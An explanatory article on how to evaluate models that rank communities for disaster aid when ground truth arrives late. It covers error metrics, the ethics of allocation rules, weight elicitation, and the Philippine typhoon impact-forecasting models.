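# How to check AI models that rank communities for disaster aid when the facts arrive late

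## How relief is ranked and when the facts arrive

When a cyclone, flood or earthquake strikes, relief agencies rarely have enough food, cash, shelter and staff for everyone it hurts, so they have to rank which districts, towns or villages to help first. Officials long based this ranking on radio reports, visits and local knowledge. Agencies now also use statistical and machine-learning models, which combine weather forecasts, satellite images, census tables and records of past disasters into a score for each community.

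A score that ranks communities for disaster aid is hard to check, mostly because agencies act within days. Reliable measurements of who was hurt, and how badly, come weeks, months or years later, and for some places they never come. Until then, evaluators can only compare the model's ranking with partial records, and the places with good records are not always the ones with the worst losses.

### How scarce aid is

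Each December the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) surveys the world's emergencies in its Global Humanitarian Overview and asks donors for money. In the 2027 edition, it estimated that 234 million people were in need. It plans to reach 148 million of them with $37 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026).

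Press reports give different figures for how much of the 2026 appeal donors funded. The Associated Press story in Noovo Info's *L'ONU a besoin de 37 milliards $ US* (2026) gives 46% of an appeal that had grown from $33 billion to $35 billion during the year. The Reuters story in Al-Monitor's *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) gives 71%. Both probably describe the same money, because 46% of $35 billion and 71% of the $23 billion that OCHA prioritized at the launch, according to Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), each come to about $16 billion. Agencies reached 95 million people in 2026, while 31 million with severe needs got nothing because money or access was lacking, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026).

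Relief efforts after a sudden storm compete for a small part of these sums. According to a summary on a European Commission site, 95% of UN appeal funding in 2025 went to protracted crises. Heilprin (2026) reported in *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data* that the cuts also put sources of evidence at risk, including monitoring systems, assessments and institutional records.

Agencies hope that AI will make their remaining resources go further. The International Rescue Committee, a large aid charity, counts 20 AI projects of its own in *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes an AI legal assistant for lawyers who represent refugees, and trucks that World Food Programme staff will steer remotely through dangerous terrain. Two tools from Disha, a UN initiative, don't rank communities themselves, but an agency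 can build a ranking on either. One uses anonymised phone data to show where people flee in a disaster. The other estimates building damage by comparing satellite images from before and after an event, such as the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026.

### Hazard, damage, need and benefit

The phrase "the worst-hit places" conflates four quantities. Hazard is the physical event at a given spot, measured by wind speed, rainfall or flood depth. Damage is what the hazard breaks, such as houses, crops, roads and power lines. Need is what people then lack to stay alive, healthy and safe, and it depends on their savings, their age and the state of the nearest clinic as well as on the damage to their homes. Benefit is how much better people would fare with aid than without it.

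Even in ordinary cases, the strength of the hazard, the damage, the need for help and the benefit of a delivery can differ widely within one community. A town of concrete houses can take the strongest wind and lose few roofs, while a weaker wind flattens a village of bamboo houses inland. In a neighbourhood with no visible damage, people may be at risk of dying because the dialysis centre has no electricity. And a village in desperate need may gain nothing from a particular convoy if the bridge is down or another agency delivered the same goods the day before.

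Models mostly predict hazard or damage, because instruments and cameras can measure them. Each is a proxy for the welfare target, which is the improvement in people's lives that the agency wants from its aid, including whatever priority its moral rule gives to the worst off. Benefit is the closest of the four to that target and the hardest to observe. A village either gets the aid or does not, so researchers cannot see both outcomes in the same village and have to estimate the difference by comparing groups.

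### From forecast to final count

When a cyclone is five days away from a poor coast, a forecast of its track and strength is enough in some countries to release aid. Agencies call this anticipatory action. OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data lists three parts: a forecast-based trigger, pre-agreed action plans and pre-arranged finance. The trigger is a threshold in the forecast, like those that agencies have set for typhoons in the Philippines. Since 2020 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund has released over $100 million on triggers that OCHA helped to design.

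At this stage, agencies have only a predicted hazard, which some models convert into predicted damage. *Anticipatory action* (2022), an account by OCHA staff of their pilot schemes, acknowledges two drawbacks of acting this early. Forecasts tend to lose accuracy as lead time (the interval before the hazard arrives) grows, and agencies must choose households before anyone can see which ones the storm has hurt most. The pilots therefore tended to select people by how vulnerable they already were, because the aid was expected to do them some good even if the storm turned away. For sudden disasters, the fund splits the trigger into a readiness stage and an action stage, and holds back the money for action until the forecast is more certain. When both stages go ahead in time, agencies have chosen their districts and may have paid out cash before any damage occurs.

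Satellite damage maps follow hours to days after landfall. Analysts at the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service and the UN Satellite Centre, two of the main producers, mark flooded land and broken buildings, increasingly with help from image models. They measure damage visible from above, so a house with a metre of water inside can look intact if its roof is sound. Cloud can also block an optical image altogether. By the time the maps arrive, the first teams and nearby stocks are already on the move, so agencies mostly use the maps to direct the second wave of aid.

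Over the first days and weeks, government disaster offices, Red Cross volunteers and UN agencies carry out a rapid field assessment. They visit a selection of sites and ask officials and residents about water, food, shelter, health and road access. This gives the first direct picture of need, but it is rough because teams visit the places they can reach, and a local official may be guessing about conditions in the next valley. Agencies have usually launched their first funding appeal and committed much of the first round of relief before the results are complete.

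The post-disaster needs assessment takes weeks to months. The national government leads it, commonly with the World Bank, the UN and the European Union. It covers damage, economic losses and recovery costs in each sector, measured largely in money. The assessment works well for planning reconstruction budgets and loans, which are still undecided when it arrives. It is a poorer check on relief, because one wrecked hotel can count for more than a hundred huts, and because agencies handed out most of the emergency food and tarpaulins long before.

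Some months after a disaster, statistical offices, universities and aid agencies run household surveys. Interviewers ask a sample of families what they lost, what they eat and earn now, what aid they received and who has died. A well-drawn sample can include families that appear on no official list, which makes a survey the best available measure of need. If some families got aid and comparable families did not, researchers can also use the survey to estimate how much the aid helped. However, families that moved away tend to drop out of the sample. The results also arrive too late to correct the relief, though agencies can still use them to correct rebuilding grants.

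Estimates of excess mortality come last, months to many years after the storm. Epidemiologists compare the deaths in the civil register with the number they would expect without the storm. By then, all relief decisions for that storm have been made, so the estimate can only improve plans and models for later storms. The method requires a register that captures most deaths, which many poor countries lack.

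### Hurricane Maria and the long count

Puerto Rico, a US territory of about three million people, has such a register, but its first count of deaths from Hurricane Maria was still badly wrong. The hurricane made landfall there on 20 September 2017 as a category 4 storm, and the first official report put the dead at 64. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) traces the undercount to death certificates. Puerto Rico had not adopted the US protocol for documenting deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly, so a patient who died after weeks without refrigerated insulin could be registered simply as a diabetes death.

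In August 2018, eleven months after landfall, Governor Ricardo Rosselló raised the death toll from 64 to 2,975, based on a study his government had commissioned from George Washington University. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* also cites a Harvard survey from the same year that put the toll at perhaps 4,645. That survey covered about 3,300 households, and its 95% interval ran from roughly 800 to 8,500, so it showed little more than that 64 was far too low.

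Later work has narrowed the range, but estimates still differ. One review that Cowan and colleagues cite put the figure at 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths by early spring 2018. The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst treats people who left the island. The register lists 18,510 deaths from mid-September 2017 to the end of March 2018, against 16,860 a year earlier, a rise of 1,650. But the population had shrunk, so fewer deaths would have been expected. Applying the earlier death rate to the smaller population that Cowan and colleagues use raises the excess to about 2,200, and other baselines and periods raise it further.

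A death toll for the whole island cannot be used to test a ranking of communities, because it doesn't show where people died. Cowan and colleagues mapped deaths from the leading chronic causes by census tract and looked for hot spots, meaning clusters of tracts where the death rate was higher than chance would explain. Of the 147 tracts they classed as hot spots after Maria, 102 had also been hot spots the year before, and 45 were new. Both groups tended to have more residents over 65, more apartment buildings or more households without a car. The death rates are not adjusted for age, so an older neighbourhood will score high for that reason alone. Even so, the overlap suggests that a model trained only on deaths after the storm would largely reproduce a map of where people were already dying at high rates. Those residents may well deserve priority, but the map would not measure the hurricane's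 effect. The analysis appeared in February 2025, more than seven years after landfall.

Seven years may not be long enough either. In *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, Young and Hsiang (2024) examined all 501 tropical cyclones that affected the coast of the contiguous United States, which excludes Puerto Rico, between 1930 and 2015. They reconstructed the average wind each storm brought to each state and followed the state's monthly death rate for 20 years afterwards, allowing for seasons, long-run trends, national shocks and temperature. A state is often still recovering from one cyclone when the next arrives, so they used a signal-processing technique called deconvolution to separate the overlapping responses. Death rates stayed above expectation for 172 months, a little over 14 years. The average storm led to between 7,000 and 11,000 excess deaths, compared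 with an average of 24 deaths in government statistics.

A gap this large is suspicious, because a slow decline in a state's health that happened to follow its storms would look much the same. Young and Hsiang tested for this by shuffling the storms across dates and states in four different ways. They found no effect from the shuffled storms, which is good evidence against a simple artefact. The estimate is still imprecise. The range of 7,000 to 11,000 reflects different versions of the model, and the standard error on the main result is about a third of the result itself. State-level data also cannot show in which towns the deaths occurred.

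Some of the details still matter for ranking. The same wind was followed by nearly three times as many deaths per head in states where cyclones are rare as in other states, and by about three times as many among Black residents as among white residents, so hazard alone is a weak guide to harm. And 99% of the excess infant deaths came more than 21 months after the storm, among children conceived after it had passed, so no assessment in the first year could have counted them.

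### Counting a ranking's mistakes

Once a later measurement is available, a few simple ratios describe how well a model did. The best such measurement is called ground truth. In a hypothetical district of 200 villages, for example, a model flags 50 for aid, and the ground truth later shows that the storm hit 40 of the 200 badly.

| | Badly hit | Not badly hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for aid | 30 | 20 | 50 |
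| Not flagged | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged villages that were badly hit, which is 30 of 50, or 60%. The false alarm ratio is the share of flagged villages that were not badly hit, which is 20 of 50, or 40%. The false alarm rate sounds similar, but it divides the same 20 villages by all 160 that were not badly hit. That gives 12.5%, which makes the model look much better. Recall is the share of badly hit villages that the model flagged, which is 30 of 40, or 75%.

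Exclusion error is the share of those who should receive aid who are left out. If the agency means to help every badly hit village and follows the model exactly, it leaves out 10 of 40, or 25%. The error can change when it is measured in people instead of villages. If the ten missed villages have 1,000 inhabitants each and the other thirty have 500 each, the agency leaves out 10,000 of 25,000 people, or 40%.

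The budget limits these scores whatever the model. An agency that helps 50 villages when the storm hit 40 cannot get precision above 80%, and one that can afford to help only 20 cannot get recall above 50%. Within those limits, a stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and *Anticipatory action* treats the choice of trigger as a decision about which kind an agency would rather risk.

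All of these ratios assume that the table is correct. An analyst fills it in from labels, which are recorded outcomes. Their accuracy depends on reporting completeness, the share of real need in a place that reaches the records. Suppose the ten missed villages never filed a damage report. The records then show only 30 badly hit villages, all of which the model flagged, so its measured recall rises from 75% to 100%. Precision stays at 60%, so it doesn't reveal the error either, and the next model trained on those records will learn from ten villages wrongly labeled as not badly hit.

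## What a ranking of communities should aim for

Complete records would correct the labels in that table, but the table would still show only which villages were badly hit. Later measurements can't settle whether those villages should be helped first, because that depends on what the aid is for. An agency has to decide that before an evaluator can call any ranking wrong.

### The allocation problem

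Suppose an agency has a budget B, and helping community i would cost cᵢ. Write Yᵢ(1) for how well the people of community i would fare with the aid, and Yᵢ(0) for how well they would fare without it. The difference between the two is the benefit. The moral weight wᵢ is how much a unit of benefit counts when it goes to community i. The agency then has to choose the set S of communities that

maximises the sum of wᵢ × (Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)) over S, while the sum of cᵢ over S stays within B.

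In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) use almost the same expression to study how an anti-poverty programme ranks households. Their model applies equally to regions. It splits the benefit into parts such as consumption, health and schooling, gives each part its own weight, and adds a fixed value for receiving the help at all.

If every community costs the same to help, the agency can rank them by weighted benefit and fund them in order until the money runs out. If costs differ, the usual shortcut is to rank by weighted benefit per dollar, which mostly works but can miss the combination with the most total benefit. Suppose the agency has $10 million to spend, and one community costs $6 million and gains 7 units, while two others each cost $5 million and gain 5 units. The first community ranks highest, but funding it leaves too little for either of the others.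 Funding those two instead would gain 10 units.

The formula rests on two more unstated assumptions. The first is that aid to one community does nothing for its neighbours, which is false when one repaired water plant serves several communities. The second is that Y is a total over everyone in a community. If Y is an average per person, a hamlet of 50 counts as much as a town of 5,000 unless the weight includes the population.

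Predicted damage can at most help to estimate Yᵢ(0), how badly people would fare without aid. It is neither the weight nor the benefit, and it doesn't show how much of the loss this particular aid could repair. A ranking by damage is right only if weighted benefit happens to rise with damage and costs are similar. That may well hold for tarpaulins sent to villages with similar housing and roads. It is much less likely for cash, where savings and local markets matter more. In an article about their method on the development-economics site VoxDev, Björkegren and colleagues cite a study which found that the people who gain most from a cash transfer are not always the poorest.

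### Rules for choosing between communities

Giving every person the same weight leads to the rule that aid should go where it does the most good, or where it saves the most lives if survival is the outcome. Defenders of this rule argue that five deaths are worse than one, so an agency that can prevent either five deaths or one should prevent the five.

This rule favours places that are cheap to reach. Suppose one truck can feed 300 people on the coast for the price of a helicopter flight that feeds 60 in the mountains. A good measure of benefit gives more weight to a meal for someone who is starving, which solves the problem in many cases, but the 60 may still rank below the 300. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, fears that a machine without moral values would conclude that the most vulnerable are not cost-effective to help. Jennifer Rubenstein's *Between Samaritans and States* (2015) calls this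 problem the cost-effectiveness conundrum and treats it as a standing predicament of aid organisations. Defenders of the rule can answer that paying for the helicopter would mean feeding 240 fewer hungry people. This answer is convincing when the people on the coast are nearly as badly off as those in the mountains, but much less so otherwise.

Many philosophers therefore give more weight to benefits to people who are worse off. Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* is the standard statement of this view. In its moderate form, a large enough gain to a better-off community can still outweigh a small gain to a worse-off one. In its absolute form, the worst-off community always comes first, even if helping it would use the whole budget and barely improve its situation.

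Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel raised another objection to absolute priority in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009). Treating the sickest first is based only on how ill people are now, and neglects healthier patients whose disease will make them worse off later. The same problem arises in floods. A downstream town that is dry when the agency ranks it may be worse off than the top-ranked village by the time the aid trucks set out.

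The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement adopted a different standard in its Fundamental Principles of 1965. Its principle of impartiality forbids discrimination by nationality, race, religion, class or politics. Need alone should guide relief, and the most urgent cases have priority. Hugo Slim's *Humanitarian Ethics* (2015) treats impartiality and humanity as part of the goal of relief, and neutrality and independence as political means to that goal. Aid workers commonly read impartiality as aid in proportion to need. John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) offers a philosophical basis for that reading, since it holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength.

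Few people object to impartiality as a ban on discrimination, but it works less well as a formula for dividing aid. It calls for both proportional shares, which give something to everyone, and priority for urgent cases, which can give everything to a few. When supplies are short, it's unclear which should yield. Some aid, such as a water pump, is also useless if divided. And if need means only how badly off people are, following the rule can send supplies to places where they will do no good. Need can instead be defined as the suffering that aid could relieve, but that definition makes benefit part of need.

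The philosopher John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects the idea that losses to different people add up. He imagines that someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug and that six strangers will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the others needs a fifth. Taurek would flip a coin to choose between David and the other five, so that each of the six has a 50% chance, and would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

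Taurek starts from David's point of view. If David owned the drug, nobody could fairly demand that he die for five strangers. If someone told him that five deaths would be worse than one, he could reply, "Worse for whom?" Each death is a loss to the person who dies, and none of the five loses more because four others die too. In the same way, Taurek argues, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

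But Taurek also has to show that a third party may do whatever David may do, and this is the weak step. Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) tests it with a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. On Taurek's reasoning, the owner of the arm may save it and let the other person die, and a bystander has no duty that the owner lacks. It follows that the bystander has no duty to save the life. Most people find that conclusion hard to accept, and the natural way to avoid it is to say that people may favour their own limbs, while a bystander has no such reason to favour the arm.

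A relief agency is a bystander in this sense, but it also has obligations of the kind that Taurek set aside. He granted that an army doctor holding the army's drug would have to give it to five soldiers, even if the doctor would rather save a friend from another country. An agency that raises money in the name of everyone a storm has hurt seems more like that doctor than like someone who owns the drug.

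Philosophers disagree about how far Taurek meant to go. Ben Bradley reads him as holding that everyone must get an equal chance of survival, and that this chance must be as high as possible. On that reading, an agency with aid for 50 of 200 equally threatened villages would have to give each village a 25% chance, whatever its population. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that his position was weaker.

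A lottery can make sense even if it matters how many people are saved. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a coin toss between a group of 1,000,000 and one of 1,000,001, arguing that the value of the toss can exceed the value of saving one more person. Relief rankings often produce near-ties because every score has some error, so the communities in 50th and 51st place may be indistinguishable. Drawing lots among communities near the cut-off is arguably fairer than relying on tiny differences in score, and the communities not drawn give researchers a fair comparison group.

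### What medical triage does

Relief workers often borrow the word "triage" from medicine, although medicine has not solved the problem of whom to help first. After a mass-casualty accident, ambulance crews who use START, a common American protocol, spend less than a minute on each patient. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag and waits. A patient who does not breathe even after the crew opens the airway gets a black tag, and the crew moves on. Patients who breathe too fast, have poor circulation or cannot follow simple commands get a red tag and go first. The rest get a yellow tag.

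Triage gives red tags, the first priority, to patients who will probably die without quick treatment and have a fair chance with it, rather than to the worst injured. It therefore already includes a rough estimate of benefit. A ranking by severity alone would put black-tagged patients first, though they are unlikely to survive even with treatment. An agency makes much the same mistake when it ranks villages by predicted damage and sends them supplies that cannot help.

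An agency can't simply apply triage to communities as it would to patients, because the people in one village can be in very different states. Suppose two villages of 1,000 people have each lost 30% of the value of their housing. In the first, every house has lost part of its roof. In the second, 300 people have lost everything and the other 700 have lost nothing. A damage model gives both villages the same score, even though 300 people in the second have nowhere to sleep. Even a correct ranking of villages does little good if the agency then helps the wrong households.

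Ranking communities also differs from triaging patients in cost and timing. One patient takes a crew about as much effort to treat as the next, but one valley may cost ten times as much to reach as another. A crew can also re-examine a patient within minutes and change the tag, whereas a convoy takes days to arrive. In that time a road may reopen, another agency may arrive, or cholera may break out in a village that had looked fine. The agency therefore needs to estimate how much the aid will help when it arrives, but what it mostly has is an estimate of the damage on the day of the storm.

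### Three communities and one convoy

Suppose an agency can send a convoy to only one of three communities, P, Q or R. They have equal populations and cost the same to reach, and the agency knows exactly how well people in each would fare with and without aid.

| Community | Welfare without aid | Welfare with aid | Benefit | Rise in log welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| Q | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.49 |
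| R | 7 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.36 |

If the agency wants the largest total benefit, it should help R. If it wants to help the worst-off first, it should help P. The last column uses a compromise common among economists, adding up the logarithm of welfare, which puts Q first. On a log scale, a rise from 2 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 4 to 8, so a given gain counts for more when welfare is low.

All three answers belong to one family, in which an extra unit for someone at welfare level y counts for 1/yᵉ. The number e, which economists call inequality aversion, sets how fast the value of an extra unit falls as people become better off. Setting e to 0 gives total benefit, setting it to 1 gives the log rule, and very large values approach absolute priority for the worst-off. With these figures, R ranks first when e is below about 0.4, Q when it is between roughly 0.4 and 1.2, and P when it is higher.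 The agency therefore needs to know only which of these ranges its value of e falls in, not the exact value.

An equal lottery among the three communities yields an expected benefit of about 2.2, against 3 for sending the convoy to R, so treating them equally lowers the expected benefit by about 0.8. An agency that wants to respect need but cannot divide the aid could weight the lottery by need. If it measures need as the shortfall from a decent life at level 10, the needs are 8, 6 and 3, and the chances are 47%, 35% and 18%. The expected benefit then falls to 1.9.

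Another technical weakness of the log rule is that it needs a welfare scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 20 to every welfare figure leaves all the benefits unchanged but makes the log rule put R first. Consumption in dollars has a meaningful zero, but a vulnerability index with arbitrary limits of 0 and 100 does not.

Even if a model predicted all six welfare figures perfectly, the agency would still need a rule for deciding whom to help. In practice, evaluators choose this rule without noticing when they decide what to count as an error. Novissi, a cash programme in Togo, ranked people by their mobile-phone data, and Nowak cites an exclusion error of 53% for its rural evaluation. This figure counts only the omission of the poorest as an error, so judging the programme by it assumes that the poorest should come first. If the aim had been the largest gain per dollar, some of those omissions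 would have been correct. An accuracy score can show that a model predicts poverty or damage well, but it can't validate a ranking until the agency has chosen the rule.

### Where the weights come from

The most direct way to get weights is for an agency to set them as policy. A committee can fix e, or place severity classes in a strict order, then publish the decision and take responsibility for it. Few people have a view on whether e should be 1 or 2, but they can judge what each value implies. When e is 1, a unit of benefit to someone at level 2 counts 3.5 times as much as a unit to someone at level 7, and when e is 2, it counts about 12 times as much. The committee can also run the ranking under several values and see which communities change rank. Some will stay near the top under all of them, and the agency can help those communities without deciding which value is right.

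Another way to decide what a ranking should aim for is to ask people. Nowak's online study, Allot, takes about forty minutes and is available in six languages. Participants work through 27 dilemmas in which the budget never covers everyone. The software scores every option on seven ethical criteria, and participants see the scores only after their last decision. AllotNet, a model Nowak published in November 2026, should eventually learn from their answers.

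AllotNet gives each option a utility u, mostly a weighted sum of the option's features. The probability that a participant picks an option is exp(u) for that option divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the options offered. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. A single set of weights for everyone could produce an average that nobody agrees with, so AllotNet holds eight sets and mixes them according to the participant's country, language, assigned role and other circumstances.

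Real moral choices have no known correct answers to check a model against, so Nowak simulated people with preset weights. The simulation produced 5.6 million sessions and 104 million responses, and the training process never had access to the weights. AllotNet recovered the exact order of importance of the seven criteria and passed all sixteen planned checks. This is good evidence that the fitting procedure works when people choose as the simulated people do. But the simulated people mostly added up weighted scores and random noise, in the same form that AllotNet uses, so their choices cannot show that real people judge aid this way.

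Nowak has not trained anything on real answers. By late August 2026 only 12 people had responded, and Nowak set their answers aside as internal testing. In a trial run on four household surveys, AllotNet's ranking of need agreed fairly well with a standard food-consumption score in three of them, but this adds little evidence because that score is one of AllotNet's inputs. The names and weights of the criteria will stay secret until August 2030 so that future participants don't learn what the study is looking for. This is sensible for an experiment, but outsiders cannot dispute the rule until then.

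Elicited weights also leave much for the designer to decide. Before AllotNet ranks anyone for aid, it drops the weights that participants attach to a recipient's group, on the view that favouritism should not guide relief. Its planning tool then orders possible aid packages by need met per dollar and ignores household size. Large families therefore rank lower, though no participant voted for this, because meeting the same share of need costs far more for eight people than for two but counts the same.

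Another way to choose weights is to work backwards from a past ranking to the values that would justify it. This is difficult because different values can produce the same ranking. Björkegren and colleagues show that a list with the poor at the top has three possible explanations. The planners may favour the poor. They may weigh everyone equally, with the poor gaining more from the programme. Or they may favour the rich, with the poor gaining so much more that they still come first. Telling these explanations apart requires an estimate of how much each group gains.

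Björkegren and colleagues had such an estimate for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month. The government ranked households by a poverty score. It also randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two groups to estimate how much each type of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then searched for the weights that would make the official ranking most probable, given those gains.

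Indigenous households ranked well above otherwise similar households, but they also gained more from the money. After accounting for this, Björkegren and colleagues found that the ranking implicitly gave indigenous households 17.4% less weight than others, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 23% less. A policy with equal weights would have ranked them even higher. A revised poverty score in 2003 raised their implied weight slightly above that of other households. This is close to what Mexican residents wanted in a survey twenty years later, when the median answer gave indigenous households about 6.5% extra weight.

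The choice of outcome mattered as much as the choice of people. A planner who cared only about school attendance would have put richer households first, while one who cared only about consumption would have moved poor and indigenous households up the ranking.

The method works well as an audit, but it needs conditions that disaster relief seldom offers. Some characteristics must affect how much a household gains without affecting how much the planner values that household, such as the detailed mix of ages and sexes that Björkegren and colleagues used. Without such a characteristic, the method can't distinguish a planner who favours a group from one who values what the group gains. Planners may also have misjudged the gains, in which case the weights reflect their mistake and not their values. Relief agencies also rarely have a randomised launch to learn from.

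Copying inferred weights into a new model is also risky. If a district got little aid because its reports never arrived, the calculation will treat it as one that planners valued less. *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026), an opinion article in The National, describes how a model trained on past decisions learns to give forgotten crises low priority because people forgot them.

### Whether to encode the choice at all

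The same article opposes putting such choices into software at all. It argues that aid workers agree they should save lives but mean incompatible things by it, and that choosing between those meanings is a moral act that cannot be reduced to an algorithm. It warns that designers will pick the factors that are easy to count and present their own values as objective, and that software can sort millions of people without anyone feeling the weight of the decision, as a person making it would. The article cites Azmat, an elderly Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh who could not update his biometric record, lost his aid and had no person to appeal to.

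The worry about responsibility is serious, as Azmat's case shows. The claim that moral choices cannot go into code is less convincing, because the article concedes that aid workers already ration with severity scores and spreadsheets. A director who sends the convoy to Q has put Q ahead of P and R, whether or not anyone wrote down why, and an unwritten rule is harder to challenge than a written one. The PROGRESA list, for example, implied a lower weight for the indigenous households near its top, but nobody could have seen that from the list alone.

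Nowak proposes that the software may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone, and that its ranking rule should reflect the judgement of many cultures instead of one programmer's. This is better than full automation, though perhaps by less than it sounds. If the money runs out after the 50th village, the 120th is in effect rejected unless a reviewer has the time and authority to move it up.

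People who test a ranking of communities need to agree beforehand on what a good ranking is, including the weights. The International Rescue Committee was able to judge a chatbot, which ranks nobody, because its staff had first agreed on what a good answer was. *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* (Annan, 2026) recounts that staff spent six months scoring the chatbot's draft answers to displaced people on whether they were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, but about one answer in four still fell below standard, so the charity kept a person between the chatbot and its clients.

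An agency can write the rule down and still let field officers overrule the list, as long as they record their reasons. If officers keep overruling it for the same reason, the weights are probably wrong.

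## How Red Cross and UN forecasts decide where aid goes

Before a typhoon forms, relief agencies in the Philippines write down much of their rule for deciding where aid goes, in their triggers for anticipatory action. The Philippine Red Cross and the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, both use a model that predicts what share of houses a typhoon will destroy in each municipality. A data team at the Netherlands Red Cross, called 510, began building the model in 2016. The Philippine Red Cross adopted it for its typhoon plan in 2019, and OCHA followed in 2021. Both have since added rules based only on wind speed. When two typhoons struck within a week in November 2025, a wind rule, not the model, probably triggered the release of the UN's money.

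### From a storm track to a number of houses

The calculation starts with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs its forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run gives one possible track and strength for the storm. For each track, the 510 model needs every municipality's strongest wind, distance to the storm's centre and rainfall.

It combines these with facts about the place, including the number of houses, their roof and wall materials, the poverty rate, the slope of the land, the length of the coast and the share of the municipality in a landslide or storm-surge zone. There are around 40 predictors in total, according to *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*, an account by the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR).

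510 trained the model on past typhoons. After each typhoon, the Philippine social welfare department classes houses as partly or fully damaged, and this classification decides whether a family can get shelter assistance. The department publishes only totals for each municipality, so the model predicts what percentage of a municipality's houses a typhoon will fully damage, which is only a proxy for need.

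Most municipalities lose almost no houses in most storms, and a model trained on such lopsided data tends to predict low damage everywhere. The two-stage version of the model therefore first uses a classifier to predict whether the storm will destroy more than 10% of the houses in a municipality. A regressor, which outputs a number instead of a category, then estimates the percentage. Both use gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier trees.

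Multiplying the percentage by the number of houses gives the number destroyed, and repeating the calculation for every forecast run gives a probability. For example, if 30 of 50 runs lead to more than 160,000 destroyed houses, the probability of that much damage is 60%. Agencies can also use the same predictions to rank municipalities.

In *Towards a global impact-based forecasting model for tropical cyclones* (2024), Kooshki Forooshani, van den Homberg and colleagues moved the model from municipalities to a grid of cells about 11 kilometres wide. They divided each municipality's count of destroyed houses among the cells in proportion to the buildings in each cell, using Google's map of building outlines. They also dropped the predictors that exist only for the Philippines so that other countries could use the model. A first global version followed in 2026.

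To compare the versions, they left out one typhoon at a time, trained on the others and predicted which municipalities would lose more than 10% of their houses. Across the 39 typhoons in their data, 447 municipalities had losses above 10%.

| | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal version | 254 | 193 | 173 | 60% | 57% |
| Two-stage grid version | 295 | 152 | 169 | 64% | 66% |

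The better version still missed a third of the badly damaged municipalities, even though Kooshki Forooshani and colleagues used the weather that had actually occurred. An agency that must act three days ahead has only a forecast. According to figures the paper cites, ECMWF's forecasts at that range misplace the storm's centre by 150 to 200 kilometres on average.

All the versions also predicted too much damage where there was little and too little where there was a lot. If the model shrank every prediction toward the middle in the same way, the worst-hit municipality would still rank first. But the trigger compares a predicted number with a fixed threshold, so a prediction that is too low could prevent the release of money even when the ranking is roughly right.

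### The simpler alternative

A damage curve gives the share of houses that a certain wind speed destroys, usually with a separate curve for each type of building. Suppose a municipality has 600 houses of light materials and 400 of concrete. If the curves show that a given wind speed destroys 30% of the light houses and 5% of the concrete ones, the prediction is 200 houses, or 20%. Anyone in a disaster office can check that sum, but nobody can check the calculations of hundreds of boosted trees in the same way. However, a curve based on wind alone predicts the same damage for a dry storm as for one that drops a month's rain in a day.

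Red Cross and Red Crescent societies in Bangladesh and Mozambique use triggers of this simpler kind. *Evaluating the explainability and performance of an elementary versus a statistical impact-based* (Sedhain, van den Homberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Bangladeshi trigger, which combines damage curves with a weighted score of each area's vulnerability. According to UNDRR, the 510 model did better than a set of damage curves on past Philippine typhoons. The damage curves did better on Typhoon Kammuri.

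*Evaluating impact-based forecasting models for tropical cyclone anticipatory action* (2025) used the forecasts issued before Kammuri made landfall in December 2019 to work out what action each model would have triggered. The 510 model would have triggered action 81 hours ahead, but it detected only 3% of the municipalities that the storm affected, and 75% of those it flagged were false alarms. The Bangladeshi model, adapted to the Philippines, would have triggered action 72 hours ahead. It detected 17% of the affected municipalities, and 40% of those it flagged were false alarms.

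For every 100 affected municipalities, the 510 model flagged about 12, 3 of them correctly, while the damage-curve model flagged about 28, 17 of them correctly. An agency following either model would have missed most of the places that needed help.

The simpler model clearly did better on this storm, but it may not be the better model overall. Kammuri strayed far from its forecast track, so the errors in all the municipalities come from the same mistake. A hundred municipalities in one storm are therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred. Two equally good models would each win about half of all storms, so a single win is no evidence of skill. Even five wins out of five would happen by luck about one time in 16, and six out of six about 3% of the time.

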